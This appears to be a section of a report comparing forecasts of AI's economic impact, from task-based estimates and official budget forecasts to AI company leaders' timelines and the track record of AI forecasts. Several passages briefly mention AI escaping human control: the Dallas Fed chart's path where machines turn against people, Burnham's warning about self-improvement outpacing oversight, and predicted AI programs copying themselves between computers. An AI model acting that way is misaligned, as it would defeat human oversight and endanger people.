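Other economists estimate AI's effect by adding up its savings on individual tasks. The economist Daron Acemoglu published the best-known estimate of this kind in April 2024. According to Cunningham, Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect 20% of tasks in the US economy and that firms could profitably automate 23% of those within ten years. Each automated task would save 27% of its labour cost. Since labour makes up a little over half of all costs, this lowers the total cost of the task by about 15%. The gain in TFP is then

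0.20 × 0.23 × 0.154 = 0.7%

over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu lowered the ten-year figure to 0.53% to allow for tasks that are harder for AI to learn.

Doubling all three inputs would make the gain eight times as large, but still less than 0.6 points a year. The method counts savings on work people already do. It holds AI's abilities close to those researchers measured in 2023 and leaves out any effect of AI on the pace of research.

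The estimates depend heavily on the inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula but interpreted the evidence differently, and estimated 0.68 points a year, nearly ten times Acemoglu's figure. They also estimated 0.8 to 1.3 points by assuming that AI would raise productivity as much as computers or electricity had.

Several institutions have published estimates close to Acemoglu's, but they are not independent of his. The International Monetary Fund's estimate for Europe uses almost the same three inputs, and European Central Bank research uses the same framework. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, also assumes that firms will automate 23% of exposed tasks. It allows the saving on each task to rise from 25% to 40% over several decades but leaves out new products. It estimates that AI will make GDP 1.5% higher in 2035 and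 3.7% higher in 2075.

### Forecasts on one scale

Goldman Sachs was much more optimistic in March 2023, when its economists estimated that AI could add almost 1.5 points a year to US labour productivity growth. They assumed that AI's ability would stay fixed at tasks rated up to 4 on a seven-point difficulty scale, and they left out physical work. The bank's forecast of about 2% growth for 2025–2029 is consistent with this, because the 1.5-point estimate applies to the ten years after businesses widely adopt AI. The Bank for International Settlements used 1.5 points in its model in 2024, but took that number partly from Goldman Sachs, so it is not a second estimate.

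In May 2023, Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek accounted for AI's effect on research in a simple way. They supposed that AI makes knowledge workers 30% more productive and that knowledge work is 60% of the economy, which raises output by 18% over ten years. They then added one percentage point a year for faster innovation to the 1.5% annual productivity growth they expected without AI. Over 20 years, these assumptions give 1.18 × 1.025^20 = 1.93, so output nearly doubles. Much of the gain comes from the extra point for innovation, which they assumed rather than derived.

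Korinek and Donghyun Suh went much further in March 2024. In their main scenario, AI can do all human work within 20 years and the economy grows by about 18% a year. That growth comes from machines replacing scarce workers, not from faster research. Epoch AI's GATE model includes both effects, and its standard settings produce growth of 30% a year by 2035.

The table orders these forecasts by size. For the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey, it shows how far their 2045–2049 forecasts exceed the slow scenario, which already includes some effect from AI. The last two rows give total growth because the increase over normal growth is only slightly smaller.

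| Forecast | Date | Effect on yearly growth | AI's abilities | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | April 2024 | +0.07 points (TFP) | Fixed | Left out |
| Penn Wharton | September 2025 | +0.15 points | Savings rise slowly | Left out |
| International Monetary Fund (Europe) | April 2025 | +0.2 points | Fixed | Left out |
| Karger and colleagues, economists | 2025–2026 | +0.5 points, or +1.5 if progress is rapid | Improve until at least 2030 | Part of each scenario |
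| Aghion and Bunel | June 2024 | +0.7 to +1.3 points | Comparable to earlier technologies | Left out |
| Goldman Sachs | March 2023 | +1.5 points (labour productivity) | Fixed | Left out |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | May 2023 | +2.8 points | Fixed | One point assumed |
| Korinek and Suh | March 2024 | 18% in total | All work within 20 years | Left out |
| Epoch AI (GATE) | March 2025 | 30% in total | Most work within 20 years | Modelled |

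The largest gap in the table is between forecasts in which AI's abilities stay roughly constant and those in which AI can take over most work. This supports Cunningham's view, at least for published models. The survey is the exception, because the economists in it considered AI that could do nearly everything and still added only 1.5 points.

Most of the low forecasts are therefore weak evidence about the effects of automated research. Acemoglu's estimate could be right for the AI of 2023 and still be far too low for AI that runs its own laboratories. The high figures are a poor guide to what people believe. Ege Erdil, the GATE paper's lead author, said he did not personally expect US growth to average 30% over the following ten years.

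## What company leaders and policymakers say and plan for

The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expect both capable AI and ordinary economic growth. In public life, the first view comes from the heads of AI companies, who predict that their systems will soon match human researchers, and the second comes from official forecasters in Washington and London, who assume long-run growth of less than 2% a year.

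### Company leaders and their companies' documents

In early 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he gave a 90% chance that AI will amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He also expected AI to handle software engineering from start to finish within one or two years (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*).

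Amodei attributed half of the remaining 10% to shocks such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys chip factories. He attributed the other half to tasks whose results are hard to check, such as fundamental scientific discoveries, so part of his doubt concerns research itself.

Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of lines of code, and he says many people misread this to mean that companies would need 90% fewer engineers. AI could write all the code, or do 90% of engineers' tasks, before companies needed 90% fewer engineers, because the engineers could move on to other work.

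Amodei expects AI to spread through the economy much faster than any earlier technology, but not instantly, because large companies need legal approval, new security settings and changes to old software. His main evidence is Anthropic's revenue, which grew about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to $9 billion or $10 billion in 2025. He did not expect that pace to last. Three more years of it would bring revenue to $10 trillion, about a third of US GDP. Revenue measures how fast customers are adopting AI but not how much more they produce with it.

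Leaders at Google DeepMind give shorter timelines. In October 2026 the Free Press Journal reported that Demis Hassabis expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. In November his co-founder Shane Legg said there was a more than 50% chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028, and provisionally estimated it at 65%, according to Digg. The table lists these statements alongside the companies' own documents, described in earlier sections.

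| Company | Public statement or goal | More formal document |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei, early 2026: 90% chance of a "country of geniuses" within ten years | Risk report, August 2026: research is significantly faster, but less than twice as fast |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis, October 2026: AGI in two to three years. Legg, November 2026: 65% chance of Minimal AGI before 2028 | Safety report, October 2026: no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research |
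| OpenAI | Goal set in autumn 2025: an automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Follow-up on research acceleration, 2026: agents complete 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help |

The statements and the documents can both be accurate, because the statements are about the future and the documents are mostly about the present. Both indicate that people still direct most AI research. The gap between them looks widest at Google DeepMind, but AGI could arrive by 2029 without research accelerating if the current pace is fast enough.

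The share of four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents complete alone rose by 22 percentage points between March and October 2026, or about three points a month. At that rate, it would reach 88% by March 2028. OpenAI's goal is therefore roughly in line with the trend on tasks that take less than a day, but the planned system would also have to choose its own research questions, which those tasks do not test.

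None of the statements in the table predicts GDP growth. Anthropic has come closest with its Institute's scenarios, but these have no probabilities attached. The scenarios match Amodei's view that AI's abilities can be well ahead of its use.

### Reasons to exaggerate or play down

A company that is raising money has a reason to sound confident. If this drove its predictions, they should become bolder before share sales and more cautious in documents that investors can sue over. Anthropic's listing in November is a partial test, since US law makes a company liable for misleading statements in its prospectus. Anthropic's prospectus still suggested that AI could help cure major diseases, but that claim would be hard to disprove in court, so it carried little legal risk.

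Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet and does not sell its own shares, so Hassabis and Legg have less need than Amodei to impress outside investors. Their timelines are at least as short as his, which suggests that fundraising does not fully explain why company leaders give short timelines.

They do compete with him for staff. If the predictions were mainly a way to recruit, people who had left the industry should be much more sceptical than those still in it. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, is not much more sceptical. He expects a large number of hacking incidents in 2027, possibly including AI programs that copy themselves between computers, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026). A survey of former employees would be much better evidence than one interview.

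Fear of regulation could have the opposite effect and lead companies to play down what they expect. If so, their leaders should make more modest predictions to ministers than to investors, but there is little sign of this. In November, the month Anthropic listed its shares, Amodei published an essay proposing principles for AI laws, including measures to manage the pace of development. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke to Amodei and Hassabis that month and came away more worried. Warning about AI could still serve the companies' interests, since calling a product dangerous also advertises its power, and strict rules can hurt small rivals more than large companies.

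Internal plans would be harder to fake than public statements. A laboratory sure it would have an automated researcher by March 2028 would have little reason to hire junior researchers in 2027 for work that takes years to learn. It might also buy far more computing power. Patel pressed Amodei on why Anthropic does not do so.

### Official growth forecasts

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget forecasts for the US Congress, expects the economy to grow by an average of 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036, according to its director, Phillip Swagel (2026), in *The Budget and Economic Outlook*. AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* reports that the forecast includes an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year from AI. That would make the economy about 1% larger after ten years.

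| Forecaster | Growth forecast | AI's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| CBO, February 2026 | 1.8% a year, 2027–2036 | 0.1 points a year |
| Trump administration | 3.0% a year | Apparently a significant part of the forecast, but not stated separately |
| UK Office for Budget Responsibility, October 2026 | About 1.5% a year to 2031 | 0.2 points a year by the end of the period |
| IMF, October 2026 | 2.3% for the US in 2026 and in 2027 | Investment supports growth now; long-run effect uncertain |

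The administration's forecast for the size of the economy after ten years is 12% higher than the CBO's. The Washington Examiner's *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026) argues that faster productivity growth from AI appears to explain much of the difference. The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (August 2025) reported that the White House economic team already expected deregulation and an AI "productivity miracle" to raise growth and reduce debt.

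For the economy to grow by 3.0% a year, output per worker would have to grow by about 2.6% a year, slightly faster than the 2.4% of 1950 to 1973, because the CBO expects the labour force to grow by only 0.4% a year. In the CBO's historical figures, potential output grew by 3.4% a year from 1991 to 2001, with the labour force growing by 1.4% and output per potential worker by 2.0%. Repeating that productivity boom with slower labour force growth would give total growth of only 2.4%. Growth of 3.0% would be a remarkable achievement, but even the lowest double-digit rate, 10%, would be more than three times as fast as the administration's forecast.

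Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the independent body that prepares the government's official forecasts, treats AI in a similar way. Its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) forecasts that output per hour will be growing by 1.1% a year by 2031, with AI contributing 0.2 points. A year earlier, the OBR had estimated that AI could add as much as 0.8 points within ten years, according to Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025). It expected most of that gain in the second half of the ten years, which a five-year forecast would not cover.

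The OBR also looked for signs of AI in recent British data. About 30% of businesses were using AI in September 2026, twice the share two years earlier. Since late 2024, output per worker has grown by 7.6% a year in information and communication, compared with 5.6% before the pandemic. But growth also rose from 1.1% to 3.2% in hotels and restaurants, where AI probably does much less, so the OBR did not attribute the improvement to AI.

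The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027. Spending on AI equipment has helped limit the harm to growth from the war in the Middle East, according to the Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026). But the forecast assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate, as The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reports. The IMF calls medium-term prospects "lackluster" and says it "remains to be seen" whether AI will speed up productivity growth, according to Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists* (2026).

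In January the IMF estimated that AI could add between 0.1 and 0.8 percentage points a year to world growth over the medium term, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IMF Sees AI Lifting Growth but Warns of Correction Risk*. The top of that range is eight times the boost the CBO assumes for the United States, but still far below explosive growth.

When the IMF published the October forecast, its managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, used much stronger language. She called AI's effect on employment "a slow moving tsunami, but a tsunami nonetheless" and estimated that it would affect around 40% of jobs worldwide. Her estimate conflicts with the forecast less than it seems to, because the 40% includes jobs that AI improves as well as those it eliminates.

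### The Federal Reserve

Kevin Warsh, who became chair of the Federal Reserve in 2026, is more optimistic about AI than most official forecasters. Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher* quotes him calling AI "the most productivity-enhancing wave of our lifetimes". Warsh expects spending on data centres to raise prices over the next year, but he thinks AI will hold inflation down in the long run by making almost everything cheaper to produce. Blockworks suggests this long-run view is why he voted to leave interest rates unchanged while inflation was well above the Fed's 2% target.

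The Trump administration has used the same argument to call for lower rates, according to The Business Times' *US budget deficit to grow to US$1.853 trillion in FY2026* (2026). The argument seems to contradict the Ramsey rule, under which faster expected growth raises real interest rates. Whether rates should fall depends on which comes first, the extra production or the extra spending.

Suppose inflation is 2% and the neutral real rate is 1%. A central bank that wants neither to stimulate nor to slow the economy sets its interest rate at 3%. If AI makes goods cheaper before people feel richer, inflation falls and the bank can cut the rate. But if people come to expect growth to be one point faster, they start spending their future income now. With γ = 1, the neutral real rate rises to 2%, and the bank has to set its rate at 4% to keep inflation at 2%. By November 2026, investors expected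 the Fed to raise rates.

Central bankers also have to judge AI's effects from poor data. Marcello Estevão (2026), in *AI Can Lift Global Growth*, points out that GDP figures overstate AI's immediate contribution but miss some of the productivity gains that follow. The Fed could set rates too high if AI is raising what the economy can produce without anyone noticing, or too low if electricity shortages are pushing up prices at the same time.

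### The Dallas Fed's two singularities

Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas have considered much more extreme outcomes. Their chart, as described by Blockworks, shows two paths for GDP per person under a "technological singularity". On one, machines become smarter at an ever faster rate until they end scarcity by producing everything people want. On the other, machines turn against people, humanity dies out and GDP per person falls to zero.

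The red line resembles the singularity in some of the growth models described earlier. Those models assume that people survive, so they have no equivalent of the purple line. The chart became well known because central banks rarely publish charts like it, but including a path does not indicate how likely it is.

Blockworks suggests that extinction might also push interest rates to zero. But the prospect of extinction should raise rates while people are still alive to lend and borrow. Chow and colleagues' argument implies higher real rates beforehand for both lines.

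A government deciding how much to borrow learns more from less extreme scenarios, such as a boom in which the economy grows by 5% a year and wages stagnate, than from those in which scarcity ends or humanity dies out. Its debts would be easy to repay if scarcity ended and would no longer matter if humanity died out.

### Burnham's warning and the British budget

On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that the world was approaching a tipping point at which AI might improve itself without human direction. He relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. According to the Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute wrote that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The institute was "highly uncertain" but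 believed that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" at their summit in November 2027. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, it would cover human control of AI systems, openness about risks and incidents, checks by independent experts, and uses that benefit the public. Burnham will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

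The OBR had published its forecast of 1.1% productivity growth 33 days before Burnham's speech. The speech and the forecast do not strictly conflict, because Burnham was warning about what could happen and the OBR was estimating the middle of a wide range of outcomes. A 10% chance of losing control of AI would justify an urgent speech without changing a central forecast. AI could also become dangerous well before it made the country richer.

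But the government's financial planning barely allows for the future that Burnham described. The OBR tests productivity growth half a percentage point above and below its forecast, so its optimistic case is about 1.6% a year. It bases its probability ranges for GDP on past forecast errors, none of which come from a period when machines did research. On this basis, it puts the chance of GDP growth above 2.25% in 2027 at one in five. The OBR says that future uncertainties are likely to differ from past ones.

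Spending on AI safety is also small. Britain's AI Security Institute has roughly eight times the budget of its US equivalent, which receives about $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). That puts the British budget at about £60 million, or 0.004% of public spending. This would be a modest sum for a government that thought the danger was likely and close, but it does not prove that ministers are insincere, because testing models does not have to be expensive.

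In the United States, the president has dismissed the need for international guardrails, and his administration counts on AI to help the economy grow by 3% a year. The British government warns more about AI and budgets for less growth. Much of the contrast arises because the US administration makes its own forecasts, while Britain's come from the independent Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). The Congressional Budget Office, which is independent of the White House, expects even less from AI than the OBR does.

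### Why official forecasts change slowly

Official forecasters aim for the middle of the range of likely outcomes, as CBO (2026) explains in its January forecast. A small chance of a boom therefore barely affects the published figure, just as it barely affects the survey medians.

Their models also do little to account for automated research. CBO (2025) describes its approach as a Solow-type model. In the standard Solow model, the forecaster chooses the rate at which technology improves, so AI that speeds up research has no effect on the forecast unless the forecaster raises that rate. The CBO first made such an adjustment for AI in February 2026, according to CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*.

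Forecasting timetables add further delay. The projections Swagel presented in March 2026 used economic information up to 3 December 2025, when Claude led almost none of Anthropic's research. The OBR completed the main part of its October forecast on 8 September, using market prices from August.

Revisions to old data are another reason for forecasters to be slow to infer a new trend from a few good quarters. In September 2026 British statisticians changed how they measure working hours, which raised their estimate of growth in output per hour between 2010 and 2024 from 0.4% a year to 1.0%. That revision is three times as large as the effect the OBR expects from AI.

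CSIS, a Washington research institute, thinks US productivity growth has risen mostly because companies shed workers they had kept on during the pandemic, though some people credit AI. Growth in output per hour rose from about 1.3% a year in 2013–2019 to 2.4% since 2022. Growth in hours worked slowed most in the industries that had kept the most extra workers, while none of six measures of exposure to AI predicted where it slowed. A measure of total factor productivity that adjusts for how intensively companies use their workers and machines rose by only 0.07% in the year to early 2026. However, the industry data end in 2024, so they cannot show the effects of more recent AI systems.

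Small errors in an official productivity forecast can make borrowing projections wrong by hundreds of billions of dollars. CSIS cites the CBO's estimate that a lasting change of 0.1 points in productivity growth changes federal borrowing by about $300 billion over ten years, and warns that borrowing could be $2.2 trillion higher if the recent improvement in productivity growth proves temporary. By the same rule, $2.2 trillion corresponds to about 0.7 points of growth. AI accounts for only 0.1 points in the CBO's forecast, so borrowing would be about $300 billion higher if that gain did not occur.

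If forecasters are too cautious and a boom arrives, the government collects more tax than it planned and can cut taxes or spend more later, but if they assume a boom that never arrives, the government has already made promises it cannot afford. Politicians have a reason to prefer the optimistic forecast, since it lets them spend the gains in advance. An independent office that waits for clear evidence makes that harder.

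Waiting also has costs, because AI can affect a budget before it raises growth. The CBO expects a ten-year Treasury yield of 4.3% and inflation of 2.3% around 2030, which implies a real rate of about 2%. In December 2026 investors were demanding a real rate of 2.91%. If the whole federal debt of $32 trillion eventually cost 0.9 points more, annual interest payments would rise by nearly $300 billion, which is as much as the CBO's AI adjustment saves over ten years. AI is responsible for only part of the rise in yields, but even a third of that rise would add more to interest payments than the adjustment saves.

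A boom might not fix the public finances either. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, a Brookings working paper, finds that GDP growth affects projected deficits more than any other variable, but also lists ways AI could increase deficits. People might live longer and draw pensions for more years, displaced workers might need support, and governments might spend more on an AI arms race. Income could also move from wages to profits, which governments often tax less.

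Suppose that wages are 60% of an economy's income and the government taxes them at 35%, while it taxes all other income at 20%. The government collects 29% of GDP. If AI raises GDP by 30%, from 100 to 130, but total wages stay the same, tax revenue rises from 29 to 35. Revenue grows by only 21%, and its share of GDP falls to 27%.

Forecasters can examine such cases without changing the baseline. The OBR already publishes alternative scenarios for energy prices. Douglas Elmendorf, a former CBO director, and the economists Karen Dynan and Louise Sheiner have modelled the federal budget under four AI scenarios, ranging from broad productivity gains to large and permanent job losses, according to The Center Square. Official scenarios like these would let a government keep basing its borrowing on 1.8% growth while planning how it would tax profits or support unemployed workers if AI progressed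 much faster.

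## How accurate past forecasts have been

Official forecasters have not yet been tested in a period when machines did research, but there is now a short record of forecasts about AI itself. Forecasters have usually underestimated AI's abilities, and their forecasts of companies' AI spending and revenue have been less accurate still. Some prominent predictions overestimated the pace of progress, however, and growth forecasts have so far been about right.

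### What AI can do

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and specialists answered questions about threats to humanity. The outcomes of 38 questions are now known, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four of them concerned tests of AI. Three of these tests were for language models and covered competition mathematics (MATH), academic subjects (MMLU) and reading comprehension (QuALITY). The fourth was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

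| Actual outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Brier score is a common way to grade forecasters. It is the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. On the Olympiad, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% gets a score of (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95 and the specialists' forecast of 8.6% gets 0.84, so both groups did very badly.

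The specialists gave each outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four outcomes had been independent, multiplying these ratios would make the results about 65 times as likely under the specialists' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But all four resulted from the same improvement in language models. If they amount to a single event, the ratio is only about three to one.

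Across all 38 questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as the other group. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no better than the formula.

The institute's later panel of specialists, LEAP, came closer on a question with a shorter horizon. In summer 2025 the best AI model solved 19% of FrontierMath, a set of problems that can each take expert mathematicians hours or days. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert expected 31% by the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* puts the actual figure at 40.7%. The typical expert had given a one-in-four chance of a score above 41.3%, so the result was high but within the range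 experts thought plausible.

LEAP's largest miss was on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that in August and September 2025, the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by the end of 2027. The figures were 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040.

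On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had solved the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that the agents took 88 hours and built on a strategy two human mathematicians had developed. Another model then formalised the proof in Lean. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis described earlier, which settled another of the seven problems, followed in November.

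The official scoring may not count this as a miss. The Clay Mathematics Institute accepts a solution only at least two years after publication, so the question for 2027 will probably resolve as "No". The experts' 10% would then earn an excellent Brier score of 0.01. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he answered 2% for 2027 because of this rule. The only earlier solution was accepted after seven years, and a similar delay would also run past 2030.

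Some experts allowed for the rule, so their 20% forecast for 2030 reflects doubts about how long the formalities would take as well as doubts about AI. The forecast for 2040 is easier to interpret because a delay of a few years affects it much less. The median expert gave AI a 60% chance of succeeding by 2040, and it succeeded within a year of the survey. Metaculus users also expected a longer wait. In late 2025, the median forecast on a question by isinlor (2020) was that the next Millennium problem would be solved in September 2031, with or without AI.

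A forecast that LEAP's experts made in spring 2026 may also prove too low. They forecast the length of the longest software task that an AI model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The baseline was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). That result was already above the public's forecast and close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

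Good forecasters should be as likely to revise their views in one direction as in the other. AI specialists have mostly revised towards faster progress. Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues found that 2,778 AI researchers surveyed in October 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, LEAP's experts and superforecasters also raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040. Most individual answers barely changed, though, and 11% of participants lowered theirs by more than one point on a scale from 5 to 10.

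### Predictions that were too fast

AI enthusiasts have not always underestimated progress. Epoch AI scored a survey in which 421 people forecast AI's progress during 2025. The respondents were much more optimistic than LEAP's experts, as half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

| Test | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
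|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of the survey's forecasts were nearly exact, two were too low and one was too high. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a stronger model, o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% by the company's own measurement. People who answered after the announcement therefore had an easier task. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

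The best-known forecast of fast AI progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario had the best SWE-bench score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual score reached only 74.5% by then and was still below 85% at the end of the year. AI had also sped up AI research less than the scenario assumed.

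In summer 2026, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) raised the group's estimate of the pace of AI progress to between 70% and 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Part of the increase comes from leaving out the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025, where *AI 2027* had predicted faster progress than occurred. The scenario also expected China to merge its AI projects by mid-2026, which does not seem to have happened. If progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, AI companies would value AI coders above their human software engineers by mid-2027, a few months later than in the scenario.

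Company leaders have missed dates too. In January 2025, Demis Hassabis said that Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, later identified as Navier-Stokes, and might do it within a year and a half. OpenAI solved it about two months after that period ended. Hassabis was much closer than the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about such problems. Mayland, whose 40% forecast for 2030 was about twice the panel's median, gave Hassabis's statement more weight than any other evidence.

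Murphy and colleagues report that leaders of AI companies predicted human-level or superhuman AI would arrive between 2026 and 2029. The earliest of those dates has almost passed. Shane Legg gave "Minimal AGI" only a 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the AI industry, graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and counted 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong.

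### Spending on data centres

Wall Street analysts have underestimated AI spending three years in a row. At the start of both 2024 and 2025, their average forecasts implied that the hyperscalers' capital spending would grow by about 20%, but it grew by more than 50% each year, according to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025). In December 2025, the analysts' forecast for 2026 was $527 billion, up from $465 billion a few weeks earlier.

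| Year | Growth in capex that analysts expected | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 20% | More than 50% |
| 2025 | About 20% | More than 50% |
| 2026 | About 38% | About 109%, if companies meet their latest forecasts |

The last row compares the analysts' figure of $527 billion with the five-company totals given earlier, $381 billion for 2025 and about $795 billion for 2026. The comparison is approximate because Goldman Sachs may count a slightly different group of companies. Based on earlier investment booms, Goldman Sachs thought spending could exceed the analysts' figure by as much as $200 billion. The companies are on course to spend even more than that.

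The analysts wrongly expected growth to slow each time. In the third quarter of 2025, capex was 75% higher than a year earlier, and they expected growth to fall to 25% by the end of 2026. Assuming another 50% rise in 2025 would have produced a forecast of $339 billion for the five companies, compared with the $271 billion implied by the analysts' 20%.

Analysts underestimated AI spending in each of three years, but all three errors came from the same boom, so they should not be counted as independent tests. Analysts whose forecasts are too low in every year of a boom can still be far too high in the year it ends, and this record does not yet include such a year. The record also does not show whether the spending will pay off, because analysts may have been right about demand for AI and wrong only about how much managers were willing to risk.

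### Revenue

Forecasts of AI revenue missed by more than most forecasts of AI capabilities. Respondents to Epoch AI's survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

| Forecast | Predicted yearly rate | Reported yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies combined, end of 2025 (survey median) | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
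| OpenAI, 2025 (*AI 2027*) | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading AI company, 2026 (*AI 2027*) | $55 billion | $81 billion (Anthropic, October) |

The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct total for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, which is far too low because revenue grew 4.8-fold.

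Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The ranges contained it 87% of the time for SWE-bench but only 58% of the time for revenue, so the revenue forecasts were overconfident as well as too low. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had less good data on AI's use in the world than on test scores.

Some revenue forecasts have been too high. OpenAI's revenue in late 2026 was about 20% below its own target, although Anthropic's exceeded expectations. Anthropic's growth may also be slowing faster than enthusiasts assumed. The AI Futures Project's summer update used growth of five to seven times a year for the leading company. Peterson cited a figure of $47 billion alongside Anthropic's May valuation. If that was Anthropic's revenue rate at the time, its revenue grew at a rate of less than four times a year from then to October.

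Investors have valued Anthropic's revenue less highly than *AI 2027* predicted for the leading company. The scenario values that company at $2.5 trillion in 2026, or 45 times its revenue. Anthropic is worth 20 times its October revenue, or 28 times on a fully diluted basis. Share prices rose more slowly than the scenario predicted, while revenue rose faster. One possible reason is that investors doubt the revenue will last or turn into profit.

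### Economic growth

There is much less evidence on the accuracy of economic growth forecasts, because most cover periods that have barely begun. Surveyed economists and official forecasters mostly expected US growth of about 2% to 2.5% a year for 2025–2029. Business output outside farming grew by 2.6% in 2025, and the IMF expects GDP to grow by 2.3% in 2026. These figures give no sign that forecasters missed a boom, and total factor productivity also grew at about its usual rate in 2025.

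The most optimistic forecasts look too high so far. The 2023 projection by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek implies productivity growth of about 4.2% a year for the first decade. If that decade had begun when they wrote, output per hour should already be growing much faster than the 2.4% a year recorded since 2022. This is only a weak test, because they described a possible path and did not fix its starting date. The effect Acemoglu forecast, 0.07 percentage points a year, is too small to test with two years of data.

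Ordinary variation in growth makes small forecast errors very hard to detect. Suppose growth in a typical year differs from its long-run average by 1.5 percentage points. Economists could tell an average of 2.5% from one of 2.0% with reasonable confidence only if the gap were at least twice the uncertainty in the average, which would take (2 × 1.5 / 0.5)² = 36 years of data. A jump to 10% would stand out within a year. Economists will therefore be able to detect a boom quickly if one comes, but they cannot use growth data to settle most of their current disagreement before 2030.

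Forecasters can also make large errors about AI companies but only small ones about the economy. In 2025 the five largest spenders invested about $110 billion more than they would have if their investment had grown by 20%. If 40% of that was spent on American construction and equipment, as in the data-centre example earlier, it added about $44 billion, or 0.14%, to GDP. The error in the revenue survey was $14.4 billion, less than 0.05% of GDP.

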